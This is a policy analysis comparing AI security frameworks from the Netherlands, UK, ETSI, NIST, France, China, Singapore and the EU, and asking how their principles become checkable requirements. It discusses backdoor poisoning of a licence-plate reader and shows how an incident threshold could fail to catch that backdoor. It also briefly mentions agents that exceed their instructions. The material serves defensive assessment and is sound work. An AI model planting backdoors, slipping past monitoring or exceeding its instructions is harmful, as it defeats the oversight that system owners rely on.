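The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) covers both conventional threats, such as supply-chain attacks, and adversarial machine learning. The attacks named in the guidelines include poisoning, evasion and probing a model for sensitive data, according to the law firm CMS's *Singapore’s Cyber Security Agency issues security guidelines for AI systems*. The advice covers a system's life from planning to disposal. *Singapore cybersecurity agency publishes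 guidelines on securing AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, contrasts this approach with hardening only the model.

France's ANSSI published security recommendations for generative AI in 2024, arranged by phase: training, integration and deployment, and operation. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the standards committee TC260 first published the same year, instead starts from types of risk, separating those inherent in the technology, such as poisoned data, from those that arise when people use it.

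NIST's taxonomy of attacks starts from the attacker's objective, while its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a project still in development, starts from how an organisation uses a system, for example as a single agent or several agents.

| Framework | Organised by | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| AIVD | Principles, with a separate list of attacks | AI and security experts in one organisation |
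| NCSC's revised principles | Five stages | Anyone who develops, deploys or operates machine learning |
| Joint guidelines (2023) | Four stages | Providers of AI systems |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Five stages | Developers, operators and those in charge of data |
| Singapore's guidelines | Stages from planning to disposal | System owners |
| BSI's introduction | Attacks | Developers |
| ANSSI's recommendations | Three phases | Organisations that build or adopt generative AI |
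| NIST's taxonomy | The attacker's objective | People who design, deploy or assess AI systems |
| NIST's overlays | Use cases | Organisations that use or develop AI |
| China's framework | Types of risk | Developers, service providers and users |

A list of stages makes it easier to assign work, because each group can find its own tasks without reading about every attack. To protect the AIVD's licence-plate reader from a backdoor, an organisation using the British code would have its buyers check the supplier, its developers keep records, its testers examine the finished model and its operators watch for odd results.

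The drawback of a stage-based framework is that nobody may notice when its tasks together protect too little against a particular attack. For example, the UK government names membership inference as a threat that organisations should consider, and tells developers to limit access to their interfaces. But it does not name a technique that limits what a model reveals about individual records, such as differential privacy, which the NCSC and its partners had mentioned in 2023. An organisation that uses a stage-based framework should therefore also go through a list of attacks and write down which measure is meant to stop each one.

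The UK government acknowledges that international frameworks have no consistent view of the stages, and ETSI maps its five stages to those in an ISO standard. End of life is probably the most useful addition since 2023. The NCSC points out that a discarded model can still reveal its training data, particularly if it runs on equipment outside a controlled building. If the licence-plate reader runs inside roadside cameras, its owner has to erase the model before selling or scrapping the cameras. The owner should also decide how long it may need to explain past decisions, and keep the relevant logs or weights for that long.

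Nearly all this security guidance assumes an attacker, but US guidance from October 2026 covers agents that exceed their instructions, a threat that doesn't involve an outside attacker. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes this guidance.

### Who has to do the work

The frameworks would give different advice to the housing association described earlier, which wants an AI assistant for its staff. The AIVD would tell it to find a trustworthy supplier. The NCSC and its partners put most of the responsibility on that supplier, because customers usually lack the access and expertise to judge a system's risks. They say the supplier should make the most secure setting the default, let customers choose whether to switch on riskier functions, provide good audit logs at no extra charge, and tell customers about any risks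 they are accepting because it can't remove them.

The agencies thank 17 organisations for contributing to the guidelines, including the large suppliers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The suppliers' involvement probably made the advice more practical, but it may also have kept out some costly measures. The guidelines are voluntary, so a supplier that helped write them does not necessarily follow them.

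The UK government divides the work by role. A "System Operator" puts a model or system to use, a "Developer" creates or adapts one, and a "Data Custodian" controls the data and its permissions. The housing association would be an operator. It would have to check its supplier, test the assistant with the developer's support before using it, and log what the assistant and its users do. If the association fine-tuned the model on its own emails, it would also become a developer and have to keep an audit trail of the training data.

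Under the government's definitions, a company that only offers or sells models, without developing or deploying them, is unlikely to be covered by the AI code and has to look to separate codes on software and cyber governance. This could exclude a platform that hosts other people's models, even though researchers have found malicious files on such platforms. A developer or operator that downloads a model still has to assess it, but no role in the AI code requires the platform to check the files.

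The eight-country guidance of March 2026 gives buyers the most direct help. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests they use it to decide what to ask of vendors. A small organisation could do this without understanding how every measure works, but would still need someone who can judge the answers.

### Is explainability a security measure?

The AIVD has a separate principle on explainability, while in the other documents it is mostly one consideration in choosing or designing a model. The NCSC wants staff to understand a model for security reasons, because they can then recognise abnormal behaviour, predict how the model will react to unfamiliar inputs and see where it needs a fixed rule around it.

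The NCSC also connects interpretability with a model's size. A model with more capacity than its data requires may memorise more of that data, behave unreliably on inputs the data does not cover, and give attackers more room to hide malware. Choosing a smaller model can therefore improve security even if nobody asks for an explanation. The NCSC acknowledges that models that are easier to interpret often predict less well.

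The 2023 guidelines mention explanations as useful for debugging, audits and legal compliance. The British code recommends explainable outputs but does not require them, and its glossary defines explainability. The ETSI standard does not define the term, so an assessor who wants to test explainability under it would have to decide what counts as an adequate explanation.

China's framework instead lists poor explainability among the technology's risks. This may differ little in practice from the Dutch principle, since both treat an opaque model as a problem. But an explainable model is not necessarily secure, and in the planted-flaw tests described earlier, the tools that worked best did not explain the model's internals.

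### How they treat foreign suppliers

The brochure from the AIVD's communications security bureau recommends trusted suppliers but does not define trust by nationality. It does not list countries whose suppliers should be avoided, even though the bureau exists partly to protect Dutch secrets from foreign states.

The documents in the British line take the same approach. The NCSC and its partners want components to come from verified developers who meet the customer's own security standards. For critical work, they also advise being ready to switch to another solution if a supplier doesn't meet those standards. This approach can apply to domestic and foreign companies alike, which is sensible because a careless supplier is dangerous in any country. But it gives little guidance on how to handle a competent supplier whose government might order it to cooperate.

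Later documents come closer to addressing this problem. In March 2026, Australia and its partners advised organisations to find out who owns a supplier and in which countries it keeps their data. ANSSI goes further for generative AI in a public cloud and recommends a host certified under SecNumCloud, a French scheme that includes protection against non-European laws. Using a certified host protects the operator's data from some foreign legal orders, but it is not evidence that a model running there is free of backdoors.

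China's 2024 framework describes export restrictions and technology barriers as a supply-chain risk, because they can cut a developer off from chips, software or other components. The AIVD focuses mainly on whether a delivered model is sound, while the Chinese framework also covers whether suppliers will be able to deliver. These concerns can conflict, because using several foreign suppliers instead of a single domestic one makes a developer less likely to be cut off but leaves more components to check.

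### Where security ends

The 2023 guidelines concern attacks on AI systems and expressly leave out tests for safety and fairness. The British code also treats AI security as a branch of cyber security. Under this approach, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of poor training data has a safety problem, and it also has a security problem if somebody poisoned the data to cause that advice.

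China's framework covers adversarial attacks and stolen models alongside bias, harmful content and effects on society. This may be partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A broad framework helps an organisation notice when one goal interferes with another, for example when logs kept for security contain private conversations. A narrower framework makes it easier to say what a security team is responsible for and to check whether it has done the work.

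The boundary is less clear for generative AI, because in what NIST calls misuse, the attacker targets the system's restrictions but the damage comes from the content the system produces. ETSI plans to cover much of this in a separate report, which will apply the standard's 13 principles to generative AI and address deepfakes, misinformation, copyright and confidentiality (ETSI, 2026). An organisation that follows only the European Standard may not have addressed these subjects.

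### Who signs with whom

The 2023 guidelines have the broadest support of the joint publications. ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security* reports support from agencies in 18 countries, including every G7 member. The UK government counts 19 international partners. Both figures are consistent with the 23 agencies listed in the guidelines, since some countries have more than one agency, and 19 agencies remain after excluding the British one and the three American ones.

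Later publications have fewer signatories:

| Country | November 2023, general guidelines | May 2025, data | March 2026, supply chain | April 2026, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Nigeria, Norway, Poland | Yes | No | No | No |
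| China, Netherlands | No | No | No | No |

Eighteen countries signed the first document, four signed the second, eight the third and five the fourth. Only Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States signed all four. Those countries and Canada, which together form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, are the five that signed the guidance on agents. Among American agencies, CISA, the NSA and the FBI all signed the 2023 and 2025 documents, but the NSA was the only American agency to sign the supply-chain guidance, and the FBI did not sign the guidance on agents.

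A missing signature does not show that a country disagrees. The Netherlands signed none of the four, yet the AIVD's advice closely follows the NCSC's. France and Germany signed only the first, but they also took part in the G7's work on lists of AI components. An agency may not have signed because it lacked the staff to review a draft in time, preferred to publish its own advice, or was not invited. None of the four publications identifies who was asked to sign.

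A company that operates in Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom can use the March 2026 guidance in all three and expect each country's agency to recognise it, because all three agencies signed it. The Dutch agency did not sign, but the measures work the same way for a company in the Netherlands. That company also has access to the European Standard through its national standards body, which had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

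### "Super Intelligence" in US documents

US agencies now write "SI" instead of "AI" because of the executive order mentioned earlier, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September. The change covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the order applies only as far as the law allows. It defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, so the guidance still covers the same systems. The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the legal one. That period ended on 28 November.

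The White House argues that the old name implies the technology merely copies human thinking. But most researchers and companies already use the new name, "superintelligence", for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds. A reader who does not know about the order could easily think that security guidance on "SI systems" covers only those systems and ignore it. Yet one of the use cases in NIST's overlays is "predictive SI", which would include the spam filter with five weights.

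NIST renamed the overlays project on 20 October, changing its abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS, but did not change earlier publications, such as its 2025 taxonomy of attacks. Giella (2026) reported on 6 December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies still wrote "AI".

Anyone searching for US guidance now has to use both "SI" and "AI". Organisations that quote US requirements in a contract should state that the two terms mean the same thing in it, especially if the other party is abroad. The US order does not bind other countries' agencies, so agencies that write joint guidance in future may have to use both names or explain which one they have chosen.

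## How do the principles become requirements, and are they followed?

The AIVD advises organisations to keep a grip on their suppliers, but an outsider would struggle to prove that an organisation had ignored this advice. To make it checkable, somebody has to turn it into a provision, a requirement that an organisation either meets or does not. The organisation then chooses a control, which is a procedure or technical measure that meets the provision, and keeps evidence that the control works.

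| Step | Example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Keep a grip on suppliers and the quality of what they deliver | AIVD |
| Provision | Developers shall release hashes of the model components they supply to others | ETSI |
| Control | Each computer compares a model's hash with the approved one before loading it | The organisation, often with help from a catalogue such as NIST's |
| Evidence | The list of approved hashes and a log of the comparisons | The organisation's staff |

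Each step makes the advice easier to check but also narrower. Checking the log can confirm that nobody swapped the model after delivery, but not that the supplier deserved to be trusted, which was the AIVD's original concern.

### "Shall" and "should"

An organisation that claims to conform to the European Standard has to meet every requirement (worded with "shall") that applies to it, but may depart from a recommendation (worded with "should") if it has a good reason. ETSI allows "must" only in quotations, presumably to avoid doubt about whether it is stronger than "shall".

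Neither word makes the standard legally binding, so a company that never claims to conform can ignore all of it without breaking any rule. In its implementation guide, the UK government is slightly stricter about recommendations and expects organisations to follow them unless they do not apply to the type of model in use.

The standard has 72 numbered provisions. By a simple count, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 only recommend something, but the proportions vary a lot between principles:

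| Principle | Provisions | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the supply chain | 6 | 6 |
| Secure the infrastructure | 6 | 5 |
| Document data, models and prompts | 6 | 3 |
| Test and evaluate | 6 | 2 |
| Monitor the system's behaviour | 4 | 1 |

The standard is therefore much stricter about how an organisation obtains a model than about how it examines one. For example, ETSI requires security testing before release but only recommends that independent testers do it.

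### The licence-plate reader

Suppose a road authority downloads a trained licence-plate reader, fine-tunes it on its own photographs and installs it in 200 roadside cameras. Under ETSI's definitions the authority is a System Operator, and because it adapts the model it is also a Developer. Its main supply-chain duties under the standard are:

1. Before it uses the outside model, it assesses the security risks, including those specific to AI. If it works with an outside provider, it also investigates that provider, and it should make sure that the provider follows the standard.
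2. If the model is poorly documented or poorly secured, it writes down why it is using the model anyway, for instance because nobody else supplies one. It adds controls to reduce the risk and shares the document with the people who will use the reader.
3. It repeats the evaluations of the released model instead of relying on the supplier's results.
4. It has a process for authenticating the model and keeping track of versions. The supplier's hashes make this possible.
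5. It tells users before it updates the model.

The UK government's guide illustrates the British version of these provisions with four scenarios: a chatbot, a fraud detector, a large language model sold as a service, and a language model that anyone can download. The fraud detector is closest to the plate reader, because a medium-sized company further trains a freely available classifier and runs it. In this scenario, only data scientists can read the training data and only machine-learning engineers can tune the model. A registry records every version, and new versions need approval before use.

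The guide also includes an incident plan, in which a 20% jump in fraud signals triggers an investigation. The team then isolates recent training data, looks for anomalies and returns to an earlier version. This would work well against a clumsy attack on the plate reader but probably not against the AIVD's criminals. If the cameras normally find no plate in 200 photographs a day, it would take 40 more failures to trigger an investigation. Five cars with the criminals' mark, each passing a camera twice a day, would add only 10 failures.

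Some of the guide's examples leave the hardest decision to the reader. One suggests limiting each user of a language model to "X requests per minute" without giving a value for X. The guide does define "regularly", which can mean anything from continuously for high risks to once a year for low ones.

For more detailed controls, the authority could turn to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST (2026) has published an outline of how some of them apply to predictive AI, which includes classifiers like this one. ETSI does not refer to individual NIST controls, so the matches in this table are a matter of interpretation:

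| ETSI provision | NIST control | Documents an assessor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Assess outside components and providers (5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-7) | SA-11(02), threat modelling and vulnerability analyses | A risk assessment dated before the purchase, the supplier's answers, the name of the person who approved it |
| Follow secure supply-chain processes, justify weak components (5.2.3-1, 5.2.3-2) | SR-04, provenance | A record of where the model and its training data came from, the written justification, the list of extra controls |
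| Authenticate components and track versions (5.2.1-2, 5.2.4-1.2) | SR-11, component authenticity; SI-07, integrity | The supplier's hashes, the log of comparisons, what staff did about any mismatch |
| Repeat evaluations (5.2.3-3) | SA-15(01), quality metrics | The test report, the hash of the model tested, a pass mark set before the test |
| Announce updates (5.2.3-4) | CM-02, baseline configuration | The version on each camera, dated notices to users |

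NIST has drafted AI-specific explanations for SA-11(02), SA-15(01) and CM-02. The other three controls are so far only candidates for the final list.

NIST's assessment procedures for SP 800-53 use three methods: examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the control itself. The third can reveal a difference between the paperwork and the cameras. An assessor could pick 20 of the 200 cameras at random, compute the hash of the model in each and compare it with the approved one. If three cameras run an unapproved version, this sample has only a 27% chance of including at least one of them:

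1 − (180 × 179 × 178) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 27%

It would be better to ask the authority to compute all 200 hashes while the assessor watches.

Even perfect documentation would not rule out a backdoor, and repeating the evaluations would not reveal one if they only measure accuracy on ordinary plates, as in the earlier example. The authority could therefore meet all six supply-chain provisions and still install the criminals' model. ETSI also requires it to analyse threats and manage the risks, and a good analysis might lead it to check photographs without a recognised plate manually, as suggested earlier. But the standard never uses the word "backdoor", so the authority has to think of that threat itself.

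### Which American documents are final?

NIST is developing two sets of guidance that would connect AI security to frameworks many organisations already use. The first, the Cyber SI Profile (formerly the Cyber AI Profile), explains what each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework means when AI is involved. For example, one outcome is that "the organization manages the credentials of its users, services and hardware". For this outcome, NIST suggests giving every AI system its own traceable identity, so that staff can tell which system did what.

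The preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has three focus areas, of which only the first, securing AI systems, is about protecting AI itself. The other two are using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

Important parts of the profile are still undecided. The draft gives each outcome a priority, but NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) presented four options for changing this, including dropping priorities. In the example used in April, managing credentials for AI systems had priority 1 under one option but was rated "Minimal" under another, which would rank outcomes by how much AI changes the usual work. These ratings can both be right, since a task can be both urgent and familiar, but a company that had planned its budget around the draft would get very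 different advice depending on the option chosen.

The second set is the control overlays from COSIS, the project that NIST renamed in October. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular use by selecting controls, suggesting values and adding explanations. NIST plans a general volume and four others, on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
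| SP 800-53 catalogue, baselines and assessment procedures | Final |
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Final |
| Taxonomy of attacks, 2025 edition | Final, with a draft successor |
| Cyber SI Profile | Preliminary draft of 16 December 2025 |
| Overlays: general volume and predictive AI | Annotated outline of January 2026 |
| Overlays: generative AI, developers and agents | Planned |

The general security documents are final, but the profile and overlays that adapt them to AI are not. Comments on the profile closed on 30 January, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November. The project's roadmap includes an initial public draft, another workshop and possibly a second draft before the final version. Participants' concerns at the January workshop included the profile's stability over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary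 Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*).

The overlays are behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then postponed it to between April and June 2026. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still offered the January outline for download. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

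### What is binding?

The British code and the European Standard are voluntary. US federal agencies must use SP 800-53 for most of their systems, but NIST says the overlays are suggestions and organisations can use as many or as few as they like. Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs may use the profile as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care.

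The EU's AI Act is binding, but its security duties mostly concern high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers have to take measures against five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
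- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The attacks covered match the AIVD's fairly well, with backdoors falling under the two kinds of poisoning, and extraction, inversion and membership inference under confidentiality. The words "where appropriate" leave room for the risk-based approach that the AIVD prefers.

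Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The ETSI standard also requires logs but sets no minimum period for keeping them.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and some law enforcement. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), an amending regulation postponed this to 2 December 2027 without changing the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and has applied since August 2026. The European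 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only bought itself time. That time may be useful for security, because providers also lack a finished standard to work from. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially listed for this purpose, is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting the standard intended for Article 15, prEN 18282, when the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. ETSI has finished its own standard, but it lists the AI Act only among its background references, and conforming to that standard does not by itself give a provider the presumption.

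Article 15 may not apply to the road authority. A number plate is not a biometric feature, and a reader that only compares plates with a list of wanted cars does not clearly match any use in Annex III. Article 15 could apply if the authority used the readings to assess how likely a driver was to commit a crime.

A buyer can still create binding duties through its contract with the supplier. PIANOo's *Module bij de Modelovereenkomst ARBIT-2022 voor de levering van een AI-systeem* (2024), from the Dutch government's procurement centre, is a set of model clauses for buying AI that poses a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Its definition of the AI system includes any new versions, so the supplier's duties extend beyond the version the buyer tested. A buyer could also write ETSI's provisions into the contract, which would make a voluntary "should" enforceable in court. That works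 only if the supplier agrees, and a free model downloaded from the internet usually comes with no such contract.

### How large are the gaps?

NIST's outline describes a way to measure how far ordinary security controls already protect AI systems. NIST staff map each attack in the 2025 taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls, then check which of those controls are in the "moderate baseline", the set that NIST assumes an organisation already has in place. Of the 11 controls the outline uses as examples, five are in the baseline, including least privilege and vulnerability scanning, and six are not, including threat modelling by developers and preventing data from leaving the system.

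On this count, a well-run organisation would lack more than half the controls it needs, but the proportion could change a lot, because NIST chose the 11 controls to illustrate the format and the outline names another 48 possible controls. The count also gives every control equal weight. The assumption that organisations have the whole baseline in place is generous, and NIST seems to recognise this, since it asked reviewers for alternatives.

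The mapping also depends on judgement. A control for detecting denial-of-service attacks refers to the taxonomy's entry for model extraction. None of the 11 controls refers to NISTAML.023, the entry for backdoor poisoning, although several would help against it. Someone who used the outline to look up defences for the licence-plate reader could easily conclude there were none.

Even where a control exists, it may not require anything specific to AI. In all 11 examples, NIST leaves the control's wording unchanged and adds explanation, which SP 800-53 treats as guidance rather than part of the requirement. NIST suggests a parameter value for only one control, vulnerability scanning, which it suggests repeating when the system is deployed and after significant changes to the model. An organisation could therefore pass an assessment of the other ten without doing anything differently for AI.

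### Who follows the guidance?

There is very little good evidence on whether organisations follow the principles. No official survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured, provision by provision, how many organisations meet the British code or the European Standard. In the UK government's consultation, 80% of respondents supported the plan, but this doesn't show whether they had carried it out.

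One reason is that, according to TNO, there is no widely accepted method for assessing the security of AI systems or verifying that they comply with European and Dutch rules. Developers often assess their own models, with little independent validation. The UK government left conformity checks out of its guide because standards bodies write those separately. ETSI has since provided a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate systems against its standard, which gives assessors a common starting point.

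Official audits have not filled the gap either. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, is mainly about using AI for attack and defence. It draws on documents, interviews and a multi-day expert meeting, not on a representative sample of organisations. Several of the experts named fragmented regulation as a key challenge, and one of the report's 16 policy options is to harmonise security requirements.

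One incident in the report suggests that some organisations have yet to take much more basic steps. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords, and reportedly got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. One case is not enough to establish how common such failures are, but an organisation with these weaknesses would probably gain more from better passwords than from adversarial training.

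Any future survey will depend heavily on its questions. The road authority might answer these three quite differently:

| Question | What a "yes" shows |
|---|---|
| Do you have a policy on AI security? | A document exists |
| Did you repeat the evaluations of the last model you put into use? | Somebody says they did the work |
| Can you show the results and the hash of the model you tested? | An outsider can check the work |

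The number of relevant organisations in the sample also matters, because many provisions apply only to those that build or adapt models. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 companies, of which 200 use AI and 20 adapt models. If half of each group answers yes to a question, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the 200 and 22 for the 20. The second result would be close to useless despite the size of the whole survey.

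### Does following it reduce incidents?

Researchers do not seem to have shown that organisations following this guidance suffer fewer or smaller incidents. The experiments in earlier sections support some of the advice, but they tested individual measures, such as adversarial training or checks on an agent's requests, rather than the effect of adopting a whole framework.

Such a study would have to be large. If 5% of organisations had a serious AI security incident each year and the guidance halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to separate the effect of the guidance from that of money and skill, since companies that follow it probably have better security teams anyway.

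Better logging could make the guidance look harmful, because companies that follow it would notice more of their incidents. Suppose two groups of companies each have 40 incidents, and the group that follows the guidance notices 30 while the other notices 10. In a survey of reported incidents, following the guidance would appear to triple the risk. The comparison would be fairer if outside testers attacked both groups in the same way, though only for the attacks they tried.

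### Is a checklist better than nothing?

The AIVD left a checklist out of its brochure because it feared that one would create false confidence. It compares its principles with those for writing secure code, which programmers apply with judgement. The licence-plate reader case supports this view, because the authority could meet every supply-chain provision and still miss the backdoor. Checklists can also go out of date. The standard ETSI adopted in December 2025 refers to the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which NIST had already replaced.

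Provisions are useful because people forget even things they know are important. LiteLLM's staff had marked the exposed key for revocation, but nobody revoked it for 136 days. It might have helped to have a provision requiring someone outside the team to confirm each revocation within a day and keep a log as proof. A principle about handling keys carefully would not have, because the staff already agreed with it. Provisions also let a buyer compare two suppliers, which is nearly impossible if each only promises to take security seriously.

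How well a provision works depends on how it is written. Two assessors will almost always agree on whether a developer has published a hash. They can agree that a written justification for using a weak component exists but disagree on whether it is sound. They have little basis for agreeing on whether a system is "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", another of ETSI's requirements. The AIVD's objection is strongest against provisions that require a written justification, where an organisation can pass by producing a document that nobody reads critically.

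NIST's quality metrics offer a way to combine the two approaches. An organisation sets its own pass mark according to its risks, and is not expected to deploy a model that falls below it. Setting the pass mark requires the judgement the AIVD wants, and an assessor can test the result. For the plate reader, the authority might require staff to review photographs without a recognised plate within 24 hours, with fewer than 1 in 1,000 left unreviewed. An assessor could check this from the logs in an afternoon, but the authority would first have to realise that those photographs need reviewing.
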